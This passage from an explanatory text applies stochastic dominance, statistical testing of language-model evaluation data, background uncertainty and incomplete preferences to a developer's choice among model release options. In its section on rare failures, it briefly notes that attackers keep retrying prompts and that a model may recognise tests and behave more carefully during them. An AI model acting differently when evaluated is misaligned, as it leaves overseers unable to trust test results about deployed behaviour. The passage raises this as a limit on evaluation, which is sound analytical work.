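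Leshno and Levy also defined an almost second-order rule, but it had a flaw. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2013) recount in *A Note on Almost Stochastic Dominance* that Tzeng, Huang and Shih found a case in which one option dominates under this rule even though a person in the permitted class prefers the other. Tzeng and colleagues repaired the definition by comparing the accumulated areas under the distribution functions. Guo and colleagues then showed that under the repaired rule, almost first-order dominance no longer implies almost second-order dominance. In their example, one gamble pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and the other pays 1/3 for certain. The violation is 1/3 by the first-order measure but 2/3 by the repaired second-order one, above the limit of one half.

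In the running example, the repaired measure, taken over values from -300 to 10, puts the violation for General release over Trusted access at about 99%, so no permitted ε ranks General release first. The people who must agree now include those for whom each further unit of loss is worse than the last, and they give a loss of 300 great weight. These corrections don't affect the almost first-order rule. A developer that relies on the almost first-order rule to justify General release should say so, because a rule with "second-order" in its name sounds more cautious but may give a different answer.

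### Is dominance too weak for rare catastrophes?

*Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026) calls exact dominance "often too demanding", because an option that has any chance of falling below a fixed benchmark cannot have first-order dominance over it. The same is true of second-order dominance. For example, a release with a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a single unit and an otherwise certain gain of a million does not dominate Withhold. Withhold, however, has second-order dominance over any risky release with an expected value of zero or less. A developer comparing a release with withholding can therefore use second-order dominance to reject the release, but never to approve one that might do net harm. Almost any release of a capable model might do net harm, so a developer that required dominance before releasing such a model would almost never release one.

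But the second-order ranking can change when a catastrophe becomes worse or more likely. If a strong attempt under General release caused a loss of more than about 596 units instead of 300, Trusted access would have second-order dominance over it. The same happens at a loss of 300 if the probability of a strong attempt is above about 2.0%, the break-even point between these two options. Above that point, everyone who is not risk-seeking should prefer Trusted access. Below it, General release has the higher expected value, but some risk-averse people still prefer Trusted access, so second-order dominance does not rank the two. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) shows that in such cases, enough independent background risk can make the option with the higher expected value dominant.

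Because second-order dominance depends on expected values, tiny probabilities can change its result. If General release carried the one-in-ten-million chance of losing a billion units, both Trusted access and Withhold would dominate it, but at one in ten billion neither would. Expected value has the same problem, but under second-order dominance tiny probabilities can only be grounds for rejecting General release in favour of these safer options, never for approving it.

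The case for still using dominance is that it removes options with few assumptions. The board could drop Open weights using only the table and the assumptions that more value is better and that nobody should be risk-seeking, without settling how much more a loss counts than a gain. The three remaining options each suit some risk-averse people. General release is best if the weight on losses is below about 2.06, Trusted access is best from there to 19.8, and Withhold is best above that. Any rule that chooses among them has to exclude some of these attitudes to risk, and a board that wants such a rule should defend the exclusion openly.

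In *Extending the Applicability of Stochastic Dominance Decision Rules*, Viscusi (1972) saw a similar advantage for public investment, where a government cannot know the detailed preferences of everyone it serves. One of his conditions for using dominance is that it holds for everyone affected, and a release is unlikely to meet that condition. An academic who wants to study the weights may gain only if the developer publishes them, while a hospital patient may gain nothing and bear much of the risk. For the academic, General release does not dominate Open weights. The board's result holds for the total across everyone, which depends on how the board added up their gains and losses.

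## Testing for dominance with evaluation data

The running example gives the full distribution of outcomes for every release option. A real developer has only test results, perhaps a few thousand scored responses from each of two models, and must judge from these samples whether one model's distribution dominates the other's.

Two recent methods use such samples to control the worst responses. The usual safety training for language models limits the average harmfulness of responses, as scored by another model, but the average can be low even when a few responses are very harmful. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces this limit with first-order dominance, which requires the trained model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. This standard is relative, so a model can meet it and still produce very harmful responses if the reference model does.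 *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets an absolute limit. People rate a model's responses to a random sample of prompts, and the method uses these ratings to choose a setting that keeps a measure of tail risk below a limit α with probability at least 1 - δ. The user chooses α, δ and how much weight the worst responses get.

### From samples to a test

A test starts by replacing each unknown distribution function with an empirical one:

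F_n(t) = (number of observations at or below t) / n.

Two empirical functions may cross by chance even if one true distribution dominates the other. The empirical functions also give no information about outcomes worse than the worst one observed, where dominance must also hold. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues explain in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) that exact dominance is therefore hard to test with a finite sample, so they test for almost dominance, which allows a small violation.

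Their statistic compares quantiles. The quantile Q(p) is the value that separates the worst fraction p of outcomes from the rest. The violation of first-order dominance of A over B is

ε = ∫ [Q_B(p) - Q_A(p)]₊² dp / ∫ [Q_B(p) - Q_A(p)]² dp,

where the plus sign means that the upper integral counts only the places where B is higher. The result is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A. For second-order dominance, they replace the quantiles with their running total, starting from the worst outcome.

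In the running example, squaring the gaps raises the violation ratio for General release over Trusted access from about 33%, using Leshno and Levy's areas, to about 96%. The increase is large because the gap of 280 in the worst 1% of cases, once squared, far outweighs the gaps of 4 and 6 elsewhere. The second-order version is about 50%. A developer that prefers the option with the smaller violation would therefore choose General release using the areas and Trusted access using the squared gaps, and would find the options almost tied using the second-order version. A developer that reports a violation ratio needs to state which one it used.

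The developer also needs to know how much the ratio might change with a different sample. The bootstrap estimates this by drawing n observations from the sample at random, with replacement, and recalculating the ratio, often a thousand times. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* gives conditions under which bootstrap estimates of the area version approach the right answer as the sample grows. *deep-significance* (2022) applies the squared version to neural networks, whose scores depend on chance factors such as the random seed, and computes an upper bound on the violation at a chosen confidence level. A permutation test instead pools the observations from both models, splits them at random into two groups many times, and checks how often a random split produces a difference as large as the real one.

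### The choice of null hypothesis

A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis only when the data are strong evidence against it. If the null hypothesis is that General release dominates Trusted access, a developer could pass the test by collecting too little data to reject it. A small sample leaves dominance unproven if the null hypothesis is instead that General release does not dominate Trusted access.

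A test that assumes almost dominance until the data refute it is easy to confuse with one that requires the data to establish it. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, describe an earlier test by del Barrio and colleagues as the first kind, while Nitsure and colleagues describe it as the second. Both papers' own tests require the data to establish dominance, which is also the right approach when the claim is that a release is safe.

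Sometimes the better null hypothesis is too hard to test. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022) wanted to use no dominance as the null hypothesis, but found it difficult to analyse how their statistic behaves under it. They add that for ordinary first-order dominance, a test that is sure to detect dominance given enough data seems unattainable. They instead use a permutation test, whose null hypothesis is that both classifiers have the same distribution of scores. A significant result is therefore good evidence that the classifiers differ, but weaker evidence that one dominates the other.

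### Comparing models on several metrics

Nitsure and colleagues first compared how well 12 language models followed instructions, using eight automatic metrics and 5,000 test items. They converted each score to its percentile among all the models' scores, then combined each response's percentiles with a weighted geometric mean. Finally, they averaged each model's violations of dominance against all the others and ranked the models from lowest average to highest.

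This relative test needs no limit on the violation, but it produces a ranking even when no model comes close to dominating another. A model's average also depends on which other models are in the comparison. The first-order version would rank all five options in the running example, in the order Trusted access, Withhold, General release, Old filter, Open weights, although first-order dominance ranks only one pair of them.

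The models' scores are now only of historical interest, but one disagreement between methods still matters. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, the average share of comparisons a model wins, but close to last under the dominance tests. Mean win rate counts how often a model loses and ignores how badly. This is a good reason to distrust rankings based on counting wins, but weaker evidence against average scores, which do reflect the size of a failure.

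Nitsure and colleagues also compared their rankings with one based on ChatGPT's judgments of the same responses, which stood in for human judgments. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same order, the second-order rankings scored 0.70 to 0.75 against the ChatGPT ranking, and ranking by mean win rate scored lower. However, they also used second-order dominance to turn ChatGPT's scores into a ranking, which may have favoured their method.

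Their second comparison measured toxic language in five open models from 2023. They gave each model about 20,000 prompts, half of them toxic, and collected ten completions per prompt. Software scored the text on six metrics, including insults and threats. First-order and second-order dominance mostly gave the same ranking, with MosaicML's MPT 30B least toxic and Llama 2 70B most toxic. The ranking depended more on which text the software scored. Falcon 40B came fourth on completions alone and second on prompts and completions together.

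Combining metrics into one number can hide how they are correlated. Suppose two models are equally accurate overall and answer dangerous requests equally often, but one is accurate mainly on harmless requests and the other mainly on dangerous ones. Each metric has the same distribution for both models, although the second model is more useful to an attacker.

Rioux and colleagues keep the metrics separate. With equal numbers of responses from A and B, A dominates B if the responses can be paired one-to-one so that A's scores at least as high on every metric in every pair. To measure how far the samples are from dominance, they use optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total penalty, where a pair is penalized wherever B scores higher. The error in the plain version shrinks so slowly that with nine metrics, halving it may take 2⁹ = 512 times as much data. Rioux and colleagues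 smooth the problem so that four times as much data is enough to halve the error. However, the smoothed measure is approximate, and the penalty function in their experiments is never exactly zero, so the measure cannot confirm exact dominance.

They tested the method on the same 12 models, with nine metrics and between 100 and 5,000 responses per model. Its ranking agreed more closely with one based on ChatGPT's scores than did the rankings from two methods that first combined the metrics. They suggest this is because the method accounts for how the metrics depend on one another. However, the comparison measures agreement with ChatGPT's judgment, which may not match the judgment of people affected by a release.

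*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) compares decoding strategies, the rules by which a language model picks its next word, without weighting the metrics. It uses generalised stochastic dominance, which Jansen and colleagues had applied to classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. This form of dominance can handle both criteria where the size of a difference is meaningful, such as accuracy, and criteria where perhaps only the order is, such as a rating of how easy a classifier is to interpret. One classifier dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function that respects the order on all criteria and the size of differences where size is meaningful. A linear program checks this by searching for the utility function least favourable to the first classifier.

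Jansen and colleagues compared eight classifiers on 16 data sets by three criteria: accuracy, the area under the curve (how well a classifier separates the two categories) and the Brier score (the error in its probabilities). They treated the size of differences as meaningful for all three, so the experiment did not test mixed scales. Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, dominated the other seven classifiers in the sample. But their basic test found only one significant pair, gradient boosting over a simpler boosted model, and that result was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A test based on average ranks found three different significant pairs, and the single decision tree lost in each.

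A variant of the dominance test excludes utility functions that barely distinguish better results from worse ones. Under this variant, all seven other classifiers ranked above the single decision tree, and gradient boosting also ranked above four of the others. Jansen and colleagues count these results as significant for the whole set of comparisons. But a strict (Bonferroni) correction for 56 comparisons would require a result to exceed those from more than 99.9% of random splits. Only four results meet that threshold, all for classifiers ranked above the single tree. It is hard to confirm even a clear order in the sample with 16 data sets.

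### Judging the rule that turns data into a decision

A developer might decide in advance to release a model publicly if tests find no serious failure, and to restrict it otherwise. Abraham Wald called such a rule a statistical decision function and judged it by its average loss across possible samples in each possible state of the world. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, propose using the whole distribution of loss instead. They reject a rule if another rule's distribution of loss is at least as good in every state, by first-order stochastic dominance, and better in some state.

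The two standards agree when each state allows only two possible losses, one for a right choice and one for a wrong one, because the probability of an error then determines the whole distribution of losses. Otherwise they can differ. Manski and Tetenov's example is the James-Stein estimator, which estimates several quantities at once by shrinking noisy measurements towards zero. For three quantities, its average squared error is lower than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. But in 100 million simulated draws with true values of zero, it was more likely than the raw measurements to produce a loss above about 12. This is evidence from simulation, not a proof, that an estimator with a lower average loss can be more likely to produce a large loss.

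Manski and Tetenov also criticise the usual way of setting error rates. US guidance for medical device trials conventionally allows a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis and up to a 20% chance of wrongly keeping it. They call this unequal treatment illogical under decision theory, in which both error probabilities count and the weight given to each depends on the losses from that error.

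The release example shows how such a convention can increase expected losses. Suppose the developer could observe 100 comparable releases, and the probability of a strong attempt is either 1% or 3%. General release has the higher expected value by 2.96 units at 1%, and Trusted access by 2.76 units at 3%, so the two possible mistakes lose similar amounts. A conventional test would take 3% as the null hypothesis and allow General release only if none of the 100 releases attracted a strong attempt. At 3%, this rule wrongly chooses General release about 5% of the time, but at 1% it wrongly chooses Trusted access about 63% of the time. If the rule also allowed General release after one strong attempt, these error rates would be about 19% and 26%, and the larger of the two expected losses would fall from 1.9 units to 0.8. A cautious board could still defend the stricter rule by giving losses more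 weight, but it should then include that weight in the values it assigns to outcomes, where others can question it.

Manski and Tetenov also consider judging a rule by one quantile of its results. Unlike the average, a quantile always exists, even when losses have a heavy tail. But it doesn't depend on the size of the results beyond that point. The 5% quantile is 8 for General release and 4 for Trusted access, and the figure for General release would still be 8 if a strong attempt caused a loss of 300 million units instead of 300. Manski and Tetenov show that with a quantile above the median, even a coin toss between two treatments counts as having no shortfall from the best choice.

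### Rare failures and real outcomes

If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 - p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. A developer that sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 trials, and ruling out one above 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

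Dominance tests have the same problem, and the bootstrap can hide it. If a strong attempt has a probability of 1%, 100 releases have a 37% chance of including none. In such a sample, General release is always worth 8 or 10 and Trusted access is never worth more than 4, so the violation is zero. The bootstrap draws only from outcomes already in the sample, so every resample also has zero violation, and the test finds almost dominance with no uncertainty. One strong attempt in the sample would raise the squared violation to about 96%.

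The theorems behind the language-model tests do not cover extreme losses either. Nitsure and colleagues assume that scores lie within a fixed range, and Rioux and colleagues assume tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. These assumptions are reasonable for most benchmark scores, but they exclude the heavy-tailed losses that leave expected value undefined.

Treating every response as independent can also overstate the evidence. The toxicity study collected about 200,000 completions per model, but from only 20,000 prompts, and completions of the same prompt are likely to fail together. If none had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.0015% based on completions, while the safer bound based on prompts would be 0.015%.

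Even the safer bound holds only if later use resembles the test. Attackers search for prompts that work and keep trying. At a fixed failure rate of 0.01%, someone who makes 7,000 independent attempts has about an even chance of at least one success, and someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts. A model may also behave differently when tested. If it can recognise a test and is more careful during one, a test record with no failures bounds only its failure rate in tests, and more tests of the same kind do not fix this.

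Benchmark scores also differ from outcomes in the world. A toxicity score measures what a model writes, while the values in the running example depend on whether someone attempts an attack, how much the model helps and how much damage follows. First-order dominance in scores carries over to outcomes if a better score never leads to a worse outcome and scores convert to outcomes in the same way for both options. For second-order dominance to carry over, each additional point of score must also bring no more benefit than the one before.

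The same conversion could reasonably apply to General release and Old filter, which offer the same service to the same public. It does not apply to Trusted access and Open weights. If both used the same model without a filter, their benchmark scores would be identical, and they would differ only in who can use the model and what those people do with it.

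## How background uncertainty can create dominance

Neither form of stochastic dominance ranks General release against Trusted access if the board considers only the results of the release. But how well the world goes also depends on many things the developer doesn't control. Adding the same independent uncertainty about those things to both options can make one dominate the other, even though the difference between them in each state stays the same.

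### The theorem on independent noise

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz proved the main result in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. Let A and B be gambles with finite expected values. If A has the higher expected value, then A + Z has first-order dominance over B + Z for some random quantity Z that is independent of both. Such noise cannot make an option dominant unless its expected value is higher. Adding further independent noise to Z preserves the dominance.

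To see why noise can help, let F and G be the distribution functions of A and B, and f the density of Z. Then

P(B + Z ≤ s) - P(A + Z ≤ s) = ∫ [G(t) - F(t)] f(s - t) dt,

and A + Z dominates if this is never negative and sometimes positive. For General release over Trusted access, the bracket is negative over the large losses and positive over the gains, with the areas of 2.8 and 5.76 found earlier. The noise gives each part a weight. If its density is almost flat over any stretch of 310 units, the two parts get almost equal weights and the larger area wins.

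The theorem guarantees only that a suitable Z exists, and Z may have to be large. For a bet that pays $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, Pomatto and colleagues found noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 that makes taking the bet dominate refusing it. They also give a recipe for noise that works for every pair of gambles whose outcomes lie within a given range and whose expected values differ by at least a given amount. For outcomes within 300 of zero and a difference of 2.96, as in the running example, the recipe gives a standard deviation of about 800,000, though much less is enough for this particular pair.

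### The running example with Laplace noise

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak in the middle and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its density is e^(-|z|/b) / (2b), where b is the scale. The table gives the chance that the total (the value of the release plus the noise) is at or below each of four levels.

| Total at or below | General release, scale 300 | Trusted access, scale 300 | General release, scale 100 | Trusted access, scale 100 |
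|---|---|---|---|---|
| -600 | 6.67% | 6.68% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| -300 | 18.12% | 18.17% | 2.73% | 2.40% |
| 0 | 48.72% | 49.38% | 45.85% | 48.15% |
| 300 | 81.12% | 81.37% | 97.28% | 97.41% |

At a scale of 300, General release is less likely than the other option to have a total below any given level, not only these four, so it has first-order dominance. At a scale of 100, it is more likely to have a very bad total, and neither option dominates.

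General release is most likely to fail the test at levels of -300 and below, where its large loss gets the most weight. There the chance of a total at or below s is

½ e^(s/b) × (the average of e^(-x/b) over the option's outcomes x).

The first factor is the same for both options, so the one with the lower average is better. At a scale of 300, that is General release, with 0.9853 against 0.9876 for Trusted access. At a scale of 100, it is Trusted access, with 0.9634 against 1.0983 for General release. The order switches at a scale of about 250.

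These averages also show which attitudes to risk no longer affect the ranking once the noise is added. They give the same ranking as the utility function -e^(-x/b) would without noise. Under that function, an extra unit matters about 2.7 times as much at -300 as at zero when the scale b is 300, and about 20 times as much when b is 100. Strong aversion to losses can therefore still affect the ranking when the noise is narrow.

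At a scale of 300, General release also dominates Withhold, Old filter and Open weights. Second-order dominance had left the board with three options, but with this noise General release is best for everyone who prefers a higher total, including people who are very risk-averse.

### Why the tails decide

With normally distributed noise, General release never dominates Trusted access, however large the standard deviation. Under General release, a total of -5,000 could come from a background of -5,010 and a good release, or from a background of -4,700 and a loss of 300. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1,000, its density is about 4.5 times as high at -4,700 as at -5,010. This ratio grows without limit further into the tail, so the 1% chance of losing 300 eventually makes very low totals more likely under General release than under Trusted access. With Laplace noise, the ratio for two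 points 310 units apart stays constant throughout the tail, and a large enough scale keeps it small.

Noise with a limited range also fails, because the worst possible total would be 280 units lower under General release than under Trusted access. Pomatto and colleagues show more generally that noise must have thick tails to rank options whose best or worst outcomes are in the wrong order.

But the totals at which dominance fails under normal noise may be too unlikely to matter. With a standard deviation of 1,000, General release falls behind only for totals below about -4,100, which have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of occurring. With a standard deviation of 10,000, it falls behind only about 40 standard deviations below the mean. Noise that produces dominance can also be almost indistinguishable from normal noise, since Pomatto and colleagues construct it by mixing a very wide normal distribution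 with an arbitrarily small share of a heavier-tailed one. Whether exact dominance holds can therefore depend on events that nobody will observe.

### Tarsney's argument

Tarsney discovered the effect independently and uses it to argue that stochastic dominance can replace expected value as a general rule of choice. He starts with an agent who cares, at least in part, about the total value in the world. That total is the value of the agent's option plus a background value, which does not depend on the choice and which the agent is very unsure of.

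He then argues that this uncertainty must have large tails, meaning that the density never falls by more than some fixed proportion from one unit to the next. Otherwise the agent would have to be enormously more confident in one background total than in another that differed by a single unit, even when both were in the trillions and no evidence favoured either. Uncertainty about the size of the universe gives a more concrete reason. Astronomers know of no upper limit on its size if it is finite, and under one physically motivated prior, the probability of very large sizes shrinks much more slowly than exponentially. Finally, an agent who gives any credence to a large-tailed distribution ends up with large tails overall, because that distribution outweighs the others far from the centre. But if the credence is tiny, this happens only a very long way out, and dominance can fail closer in.

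Tarsney proves that option A dominates option B if the area in A's favour, divided by the area against it, exceeds the largest ratio between background densities at any two points no further apart than the best and worst outcomes of the two options. In the running example, the ratio of areas is 5.76/2.8, or about 2.06, and the outcomes span 310 units, so dominance is guaranteed for a Laplace background with a scale above about 430. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so dominance can also hold at smaller scales, as it did at 300 in the direct calculation. As the background gets wider, the density ratio approaches 1, and the ranking by dominance approaches the ranking by expected value.

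In one of his examples, a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a chance p of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if p is above 25%. If the background value follows a Laplace distribution with a 95% chance of being within 500 lives of zero, the gamble dominates doing nothing once p is above about 25.2%, so the agent's attitude to risk makes almost no difference to the choice.

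The result is different when the expected value depends on a tiny probability. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, its expected value would be positive for p above 0.025%, but with the same background it would dominate only above about 0.30%. A very unlikely outcome, however large, can change the chance of reaching any given level by at most its own probability.

A board member's earlier example, a one-in-ten-million chance that General release loses a billion units, shows the same effect. That chance puts General release's expected value about 97 units below that of Trusted access, but with Laplace noise of scale 300 neither option dominates. Trusted access dominates only when the scale is above about 30 million. If the chance were one in ten billion, General release would have the higher expected value, but it would dominate only at a scale above about 200 million. At smaller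 scales, very large losses would still be more likely under General release, so the two options would stay unranked.

### Is the background independent of the release?

The background uncertainty in Tarsney's argument must be independent of which option the agent chooses. A release can lead rivals to rush out their own models or drop their safeguards, and because the resulting harm depends on the developer's choice, it is not part of the background. The developer has to include this harm when valuing its release options, where it may increase the possible losses and change the options' expected values.

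The background must also be independent of how the chosen option turns out. This is harder to defend, because a strong attempt at misuse may be more likely in a world that is already going badly. Suppose the background is lower by the same amount under both options whenever someone makes a strong attempt. With Laplace noise of scale 300, a drop of about 39 units is enough to end General release's dominance over Trusted access, while at a scale of a billion the drop would have to be about 720 million units. Tarsney's argument can therefore hold despite a good deal of dependence if the background is as wide as he thinks, but counting only nearby sources of uncertainty leaves a developer little room for it. Uncertainty about what has value raises a separate problem, because a board's doubt about which beings are conscious can affect both the release's value and the background.

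### Should a developer count value it cannot affect?

It seems odd that a decision about hospital patients should depend on the welfare of beings in distant galaxies. Tarsney replies by imagining Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, making a single choice between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500 years. Tarsney thinks either choice is reasonable. Now suppose that after he chooses, a box will add a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a very wide, heavy-tailed distribution. The safe option no longer guarantees at least 100 happy years, which was the reason to choose it, and the gamble now gives a better chance of reaching 100 years or any other total. Tarsney argues that, for someone who cares about total welfare, it makes no difference whether the random years belong to the chooser or to strangers in another galaxy.

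It is a strong reply to anyone who cares about totals, even someone very risk-averse about them. It is weaker against a board that cares about the difference its own decision makes. That board wants to avoid causing a loss of 300, and the box doesn't make that loss less likely or less the board's doing. Tarsney allows for moral considerations other than total value, but he treats them as amounts to add to the same sum, and thinks they are too small to matter beside a background of this size on all but the most extreme views. A board that thinks it owes something specific to the people it puts at risk may refuse to add that obligation to the value of distant lives.

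### Is the noise real or chosen to give the result?

Pomatto and colleagues construct their noise to prove that it exists, and one of their applications involves adding it deliberately. For example, an auction designer can attach random payments so that honest bidding is best for participants with any attitude to risk. A developer could not defend General release by adding noise, because General release with a huge lottery ticket would dominate Trusted access with the same ticket, but not Trusted access without one.

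Tarsney's case therefore depends on uncertainty the developer already has. He suggests that the middle half of the distribution for the universe's total value should span at least a billion happy lives, an estimate he calls conservative. But he admits that choosing a prior for the size of the universe is fraught. He says little about an infinite universe, where the total may not be a number, except that expected value has even worse problems there. Tarsney states in the 2020 version of his paper that his calculations assume precise probabilities, which a developer may not have even for an attack on its own model.

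### Too weak or too strong?

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it "absurd" to say that options have no ranking whenever neither dominates, although he grants that the paper makes some good points. As his subtitle indicates, he would keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Tarsney answers the charge that dominance is too weak by arguing that wide background uncertainty lets it rank most ordinary options. He also argues, more modestly, that people who reject his full theory should still accept the rankings that background uncertainty creates, because most theories of rational choice already forbid choosing a dominated option.

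Tarsney worries more that the rule may require too much. If one unit in the running example were worth one life, a Laplace background as wide as he suggests would make Trusted access dominate General release because of that one-in-ten-million state, so a speculative scenario would again settle the decision. He replies that the case for obeying dominance is much stronger than our intuitions about long shots, so such a result would be a discovery rather than an objection to the rule. His reply is reasonable if the background is right. But the width of a distribution over the value of the universe then determines which long shots the board must act on and which it may ignore, and the board is hardly better placed to estimate that width than the scenario itself.

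A board that accepts the whole argument still needs to agree on the inputs. At a 1% probability of a strong attempt, a wide background makes General release dominate Trusted access. At 3%, a Laplace background with a scale above about 400 makes Trusted access dominate General release.

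## Disagreement about how to weigh benefits and harms

Board members who agree on every probability can still disagree about the values in the table. Suppose a public release would bring some medical discoveries forward by a year and slightly raise the chance of an attack that kills many people. To combine the two effects in one number, the board needs an exchange rate between them. Members may propose different rates, and a single member may find a range of rates reasonable.

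Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, doubts that there are exact rates for trading harms against benefits. She asks how many rabbits' lives would be worth sacrificing to rid the world of the common cold, and does not think the nature of value provides an answer. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, add that people can hold only a finite number of things in mind, but a complete ranking must cover infinitely many possible outcomes. Their argument has little force for a board with fifteen entries in its table, but Schoenfield's doubt applies even to a single pair of outcomes.

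### Ranking by agreement among utilities

Instead of choosing one utility function, the board can keep every function it considers reasonable. If U is the set of these functions, A is at least as good as B when

expected utility of A under u ≥ expected utility of B under u, for every u in U.

The two options are incomparable if some utility functions rank A higher and others rank B higher. Aumann took an early step towards this approach in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok gave it a general form in 2004. If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, a set of utility functions can represent them, even if the preferences are incomplete. The person then considers one gamble at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

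The rules in the earlier comparisons are special cases. Expected value uses a single function. First-order stochastic dominance uses every function that never falls as value rises, and second-order dominance uses only those that are also concave. A board can choose a smaller set that covers its members' disagreements and leaves out attitudes none of them hold.

### A weight on harms

In the running example, let w be the weight on harms. The board multiplies every negative value by w and leaves positive values unchanged, so w = 1 gives the original expected values.

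| Release option | Expected value | If w is 0.5 | If w is 1 | If w is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted access | 3.96 - 0.2w | 3.86 | 3.76 | 3.36 |
| General release | 9.72 - 3w | 8.22 | 6.72 | 0.72 |
| Old filter | 8.64 - 3.5w | 6.89 | 5.14 | -1.86 |
| Open weights | 10.8 - 13w | 4.30 | -2.2 | -28.2 |

Suppose the members' weights run from 0.5 to 3. Each option's expected value is linear in w, so an option with a higher expected value than another at both ends of the range has a higher one throughout. General release is ahead of Withhold, Old filter and Open weights at both ends, so those three drop out. It is ahead of Trusted access at 0.5 but behind it at 3, so both remain. Their expected values are equal at a w of about 2.06, the same weight that almost stochastic dominance gave.

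Withhold was still an option after the second-order dominance test. It is ruled out here only because the board's range stops at 3, far below 19.8, the value at which Withhold becomes the best option. The board therefore has to justify the upper limit of its range.

Applying w only to negative entries is a simplification, because the -300 for General release is benefit minus harm. If the release brings 10 units of benefit in every state, a strong attempt does 310 units of harm and a weak one does 2. Applying w to all of this harm, and treating Trusted access in the same way, moves the crossing point from 2.06 to about 1.97.

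The board can narrow its range by finding comparisons on which everyone agrees. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start from a class of possible preference models and discard any that conflict with a person's stated preferences. If all the members would accept a 1% chance of losing 300 for a 99% chance of gaining 5, then 4.95 - 3w must be at least zero. This rules out weights above 1.65, so General release ranks first. If they would all refuse the same risk even for a gain of 7, this rules out weights below 2.31, and Trusted access ranks first. The members should answer several such questions, because in the polluted-beach experiment people's apparent preferences depended on how the researchers asked about them.

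### The opaque sweetening puzzle

Ranking options by agreement among utilities has a consequence that some philosophers reject. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers someone with no preference between two prizes, A and B, even when one of them improves slightly. In his game, a coin toss decides which prize goes into which of two closed boxes. A second toss decides which box also gets a dollar, and the player sees it go into the right-hand box.

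| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A and $1 | B and $1 |
| Take the left box | B | A |

Each box is equally likely to hold A or B, and the right box also holds a dollar. Any utility function that assigns the dollar positive value therefore gives the right box a higher expected utility, whatever values it assigns to A and B. Yet the player has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, whichever way the coin landed.

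A developer might have to choose which of two institutes gets early access to a model. One institute's project is to design vaccines and the other's is to defend hospital networks, and the developer's board cannot rank these uses. A funding agency has assigned the projects by lot but has not announced the result, so the board does not know which institute has which project. The second institute also offers to share its safety findings with the developer, which is a small bonus.

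Bales and colleagues report that Hare saw powerful arguments on both sides. The dollar is a reason to take the right box, and the player knows of no reason to take the left one. The player would also clearly take the dollar in a simpler game that offers a closed box either with or without a dollar, and both games have the same possible results with the same probabilities. But a player who could see into the boxes would have no preference, so it seems permissible to have none now.

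Hare leaned towards taking the dollar and proposed a rule called prospectism. It permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one complete ranking that fits the person's preferences. In the weight example, prospectism permits both General release and Trusted access. *Ensemble prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2017) proposes a refinement that uses the whole set of these rankings.

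### Objections to taking the bonus

Bales and colleagues think an option is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. On this view, the player may take either box. They argue that Hare's appeal to reasons fails because the reasons for wanting each part of an outcome do not always sum to the reasons for wanting the whole. In their counterexample, a charity offers someone whose house has burnt down a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. A coin toss decides which voucher goes in which box, and the right box also gets a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and both boxes also get a suit. If it lands tails, the vouchers are swapped and there is no suit. The person cannot rank the vouchers, but would much rather have a suit and the casual voucher than anything involving the suit-shop voucher, so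 they should clearly take the left box. But each voucher and the suit are as likely to be in one box as in the other, so counting the reasons separately favours the right box because of the dollar.

This is a good objection to counting reasons separately, but it does not refute prospectism. Prospectism compares whole outcomes, and it also recommends the left box if every utility function gives the suit and casual voucher a high enough value. Bales and colleagues object to prospectism itself by replacing the coin in Hare's game with a die, so that A goes into the right box only on a six. Prospectism then permits either box, and they find it surprising that the rule requires taking the dollar only when the odds are even. But the left box now has a five-in-six chance of holding A, which would give someone who values A much more than B a reason to choose that box. The change in the rule's answer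 therefore seems justified.

Schoenfield objects that expected value matters only as a guide to actual value, so if someone is certain that neither option will lead to a better outcome than the other, neither can be compulsory. In her example, a donor cannot rank two charities and has forgotten which is to the east and which to the west. Driving east would also let the donor give a traveller a lift. Going east therefore has the higher expected value under every utility function, but Schoenfield holds that going west is permissible. She suggests that people who feel otherwise may be judging the donor's character, or thinking of ordinary cases in which one charity might turn out to be better.

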